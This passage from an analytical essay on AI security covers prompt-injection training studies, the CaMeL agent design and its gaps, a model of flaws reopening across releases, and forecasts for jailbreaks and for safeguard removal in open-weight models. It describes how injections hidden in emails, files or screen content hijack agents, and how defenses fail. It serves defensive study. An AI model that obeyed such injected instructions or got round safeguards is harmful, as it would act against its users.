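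These two studies suggest that repairs to a filter can be broad and require few resources. Retraining an agent to ignore prompt injections has given less consistent results. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a November 2026 study in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology compared two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, as sources of training examples. Both tools attacked the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. The researchers then retrained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful injections and attacked both copies with three methods not used in training.

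| | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks the tool broke | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful injections used for training | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked by the most effective new attack | 47.5% (19 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |

The larger collection produced the weaker defense. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, because with only 40 test tasks, two equally robust models would differ by this much about one time in ten. But the researchers saw the same pattern in three of their four set-ups. Both hijack rates are higher than a typical user would face, because the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected model.

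Their explanation is that once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it keeps using it. Both tools earn a reward for variety, but they measure variety by wording, and RL-Hammer's creators had reported that their tool earned the reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Thousands of successful injections may therefore contain only a few techniques. OpenAI had also written, in an earlier post on automated testing, that such attackers often repeat known strategies, and *AutoPI* (2026) notes that most prompt injection tools optimize for a high success rate and few queries, but not for variety.

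This is consistent with Peng and colleagues' finding that generating more variations of each jailbreak made their filter much better. They started with one example of each of six strategies, so their training data contained all six. The extra variations helped the filter recognize those strategies but would not have helped it recognize a new one.

The Waterloo team built a system called PIPETTE to test its explanation. PIPETTE sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards the attacking model for using a technique it hasn't used before. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded in less than 0.5 percent of attempts on average, and attackers that rewrote their injections around 250 times broke at most 10 percent of the 40 weak tasks. The protected Qwen3-4B completed 65 percent of ordinary tasks, compared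 with 62 percent for the original. Since PIPETTE changed both the attacks and the training, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from using more varied attacks.

The best evidence from commercial models is again about a single class of attack. An early version of OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, found a new type of prompt injection that worked more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI, that type of injection works less than 10 percent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of one kind of injection, Sol also failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

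However, OpenAI had been training its models against GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.3, and the finished GPT-Red could still break nearly every model up to GPT-5.5. The earlier repairs blocked the attacks OpenAI knew about and some similar ones, but a stronger attacker found others. Mythos similarly found flaws in Firefox that earlier repairs had not fixed.

### Agents that stay limited when hijacked

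Developers can also accept that a model will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions and build the agent so that this does little harm. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, and nothing else, and writes a short program that lists the steps of the task.
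2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools, such as email or a bank account.
3. When a step requires reading an email or a web page, a quarantined model with no tools of its own reads it and returns the information as data.
4. The interpreter records where each piece of data came from and checks it against security policies before using it in an action.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of unread email, and one message contains hidden instructions to forward the user's tax documents. The instructions may completely mislead the quarantined model and result in a bad summary, but that model can't send anything. The planning model never receives the message, and its program contains no step for forwarding documents, so the tax documents aren't sent.

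CaMeL thus guarantees that text from strangers cannot add actions to the plan, but the data used in the planned actions may still be false. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file, an attacker who can change the file can change the account number. The security policies are meant to catch such cases, but the jailbreak survey *SoK* points out that CaMeL relies on those policies being written correctly and on the user's own request being trustworthy.

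CaMeL completed fewer tasks with its policies on than with them off in a test reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026). The test used 16 banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public test of agents, and ran each three times. With the policies off, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs using one model and 34 using another, compared with 18 for each model with the policies on. Some of the tasks require an agent to act on untrusted text, which a strict policy forbids.

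CaMeL with policies blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but only 5 of 622 attacks had succeeded without the policies. Most of the protection in this test came from separating the two models. Adding the policies stopped the last 1 percent of attacks and reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. A bank might accept that loss, but few people would buy an assistant with that limitation. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and an attacker who knew the design would concentrate on the cases that only a policy can stop.

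Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's data tracking that could let a program reveal a secret indirectly. Their own agent runs on a system with a computer-checked proof that rules out such gaps. It completed 31 to 36 of the 48 runs, depending on the model, and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. It did so well partly because its planning model may approve certain untrusted data before reading any of it. Both successful attacks exploited that permission. The user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. A system that tracks only where data comes from cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a false one in the same file.

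The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected several agents that each used CaMeL. When one agent passed on text from a stranger, the next treated it as a request from its own user, so the stranger's instructions reached a planning model. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time with no protection, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and never when a new protocol kept instructions and data separate between agents. The protocol reduced the number of completed tasks, but by less for stronger models.

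Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect in this way, because the planning model has to prepare for everything that might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote plans with about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The resulting agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading unprotected ones. Someone who controlled part of the screen, such as an advertisement, could still trick the agent into taking the wrong branch of its plan.

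These defenses also add overhead. *Kairos* (2026) cites figures showing that CaMeL processes about 2.8 times as much input and writes about 2.7 times as much output as an ordinary agent. The Kairos system, which checks actions where they leave the agent's sandbox, adds about 18 percent overhead in normal use.

CaMeL is the closest equivalent AI has to the memory-safe languages that removed most of a class of flaws from Android's new code. In both cases, the developer prevents an entire kind of attack without finding each instance of it, and attackers can't bring it back by searching harder. When a Rust compiler rejects code, the programmer can write it another way and give the user the same feature, but when a policy stops an agent from acting on a stranger's text, the user may not get the task done, because the task was to act on that text. Stronger planning models should recover some of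 the lost tasks, but not the ones that no secure policy would allow.

### Where the share of open flaws settles

For everything else, developers have to keep repairing, and a simple model shows where that leads. Suppose an AI system has a fixed set of flaws. Before each new release, the developer closes a share c of the flaws that are open. The new model then reopens a share r of all the closed ones. If x is the share open after one release, the share open after the next is

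r + (1 − r)(1 − c)x

Over many releases this settles at

r / (1 − (1 − r)(1 − c))

In Anderson's example, the defender had a 1 percent chance of closing any given bug in a year with narrow repairs (c = 0.01), and a 63 percent chance with broad repairs that each closed 100 other bugs as well (c = 0.63). If r is 0.2, 96 percent of the flaws are open after each release with narrow repairs, and 28 percent with broad ones. These inputs are illustrative and don't describe any real developer.

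In an example with 1,000 flaws and broad repairs, 284 flaws are open. The developer closes 63 percent of them, which leaves 105. A fifth of the 895 closed flaws, or 179, reopen in the next model, which brings the number of open flaws back to 284. An attacker who searches at random still finds an open flaw, but needs about 3.4 times as long as under narrow repairs.

If the developer makes repairs while a model is in use, as a company with a hosted model can, the number of open flaws falls toward 105 before the next release. By then an attacker needs about nine times as long as under narrow repairs. New models would be easiest to break in their first weeks, the opposite of the honeymoon period seen in new software.

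The table gives the share of flaws open after each release for other values.

| Share of closed flaws that each release reopens (r) | c = 0.01 | c = 0.36 | c = 0.63 | c = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 96% | 41% | 28% | 22% |
| 0.05 | 84% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

Once repairs are fairly broad, making them last helps more than making them broader. At r = 0.2, even if a developer closed every flaw before each release, a fifth of them would be open again afterward. Raising c from 0.63 to 0.90 lowers the share of flaws that are open from 28 to 22 percent, while reducing r from 0.2 to 0.05 instead lowers it to 8 percent.

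None of the studies above measured c or r directly, but a few provide indirect evidence. The success rate of the attack class that GPT-Red discovered fell from about 95 percent against GPT-5.1 to about 10 percent against GPT-5.6. If that decline is spread evenly over five releases, c is about 0.36. This is probably too high for flaws in general, since OpenAI knew about this class and trained against it.

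When a release is easier to attack than the one before, dividing the rise in the attack success rate by the share of attempts that used to fail gives a rough minimum for r. That minimum is 5.6 percent for the step from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) ran an automated attack on Google's open-weight Gemma models that succeeded 19.0 percent of the time on Gemma 2, 33.7 percent on Gemma 3 and 12.3 percent on Gemma 4. The minimum for the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 is 18 percent, but Mitra's attack searched each model separately, and the Gemma 2 figure varied a lot between runs. An r of 0.2 therefore looks high but not absurd.

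The model leaves out several things that could change the result in either direction. Some real flaws are harder to find than others, and if developers close the easy ones first, attackers will need longer than the open share suggests. New abilities, such as a new tool or a longer memory, add flaws that no earlier repair could have closed. The model also covers only the attacker's search, but whether attackers have an advantage in the strict sense also depends on how much the developer spent to raise c or lower r, which hardly any developer has published.

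### Forecasts for chatbots, agents and open-weight models

Hosted chat models have the best prospects. A developer can retrain a separate filter every week, keep that filter when replacing the model, and test each new model against all the old jailbreaks before releasing it. These steps keep r low. If r were 0.05 and repairs were broad, about 8 percent of flaws would be open after a release, and a random search would take about 13 times as long as if all were open.

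A jailbreak that the developer notices will also stop working sooner. If finding one takes 3.4 times as long and it then lasts one week instead of ten, continuous access requires 34 times as much searching. Experts will probably keep finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended chat models. The effort each one takes will likely rise over the next several releases, then level off unless developers make repairs broader or longer-lasting. Developers that invest little will see much less of this improvement.

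To test this forecast, the same testers, with the same access and budget, would look for a universal jailbreak in each new flagship model from one developer. The forecast would be wrong if the time they needed stayed flat or fell over three releases in a row while the developer spent more on safeguards. It would also be wrong, by underestimating defense, if well-funded teams tried for years and found nothing.

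Agents will probably improve more slowly. Much of their protection comes from training, which the developer has to redo for each new model, and new tools keep adding flaws. An r of 0.2 is more plausible for agents, which leaves 28 percent of flaws open even with broad repairs. Agent use is also growing. If the hijack rate fell sixfold while agents read ten times as many malicious instructions, successful hijackings would rise by about 67 percent.

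The success rate of any fixed set of prompt injections should keep falling, but attackers with new techniques should keep hijacking agents that read strangers' text and have access to passwords or money. Companies will get most of their safety by restricting what these agents can do. CaMeL and similar designs should spread first in narrow jobs, where the planning model can plan every step in advance and few tasks depend on a stranger's instructions.

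Testers could check this forecast by attacking each new release of a general-purpose agent, with its usual permissions, using techniques its developer had not trained against. The attacker would get a fixed number of adaptive attempts, say 250 per task. If attacks succeeded on fewer than 1 percent of tasks in three successive releases, the forecast would be wrong about the limits of training. It would also be wrong if an agent with CaMeL's guarantees completed nearly as many everyday tasks as an unprotected one, since companies would then have little reason to restrict what agents may do.

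For open-weight models, the forecast rests more on reasoning than on measurements. A downloaded copy is repaired only if its owner installs the repair, so c is zero for anyone who wants to keep the flaws. Their copy never gets harder to break, while the methods for breaking it get better and cheaper. Releasing a safer successor doesn't help, because an attacker can keep using the old version. Gemma 4 resisted Mitra's attack much better than Gemma 3 did, but anyone who kept a copy of Gemma 3 still has the weaker model.

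Getting forbidden help from a given open-weight model should therefore only get easier after its release. For the public as a whole, it will get easier in steps, each time someone publishes a more capable model with removable safeguards. Honest owners, meanwhile, have to install new versions themselves, and the Android record suggests that many will do so late. They may also choose small models to save money. When Khodayari and colleagues tested models with instructions from real web pages, small models followed them 4.2 percent of the time and closed-source models 0.6 percent.

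This forecast could fail only if developers learned to build safeguards that survive further training, or left dangerous knowledge out of the model so thoroughly that restoring it was expensive. A skilled team with full access to each new open-weight model could test the forecast by recording how much it spends to make the model help with forbidden requests as well as an unprotected model would. If that cost rose with each generation until it approached the cost of training a comparable model from scratch, releasing the weights would no longer give attackers a lasting advantage.
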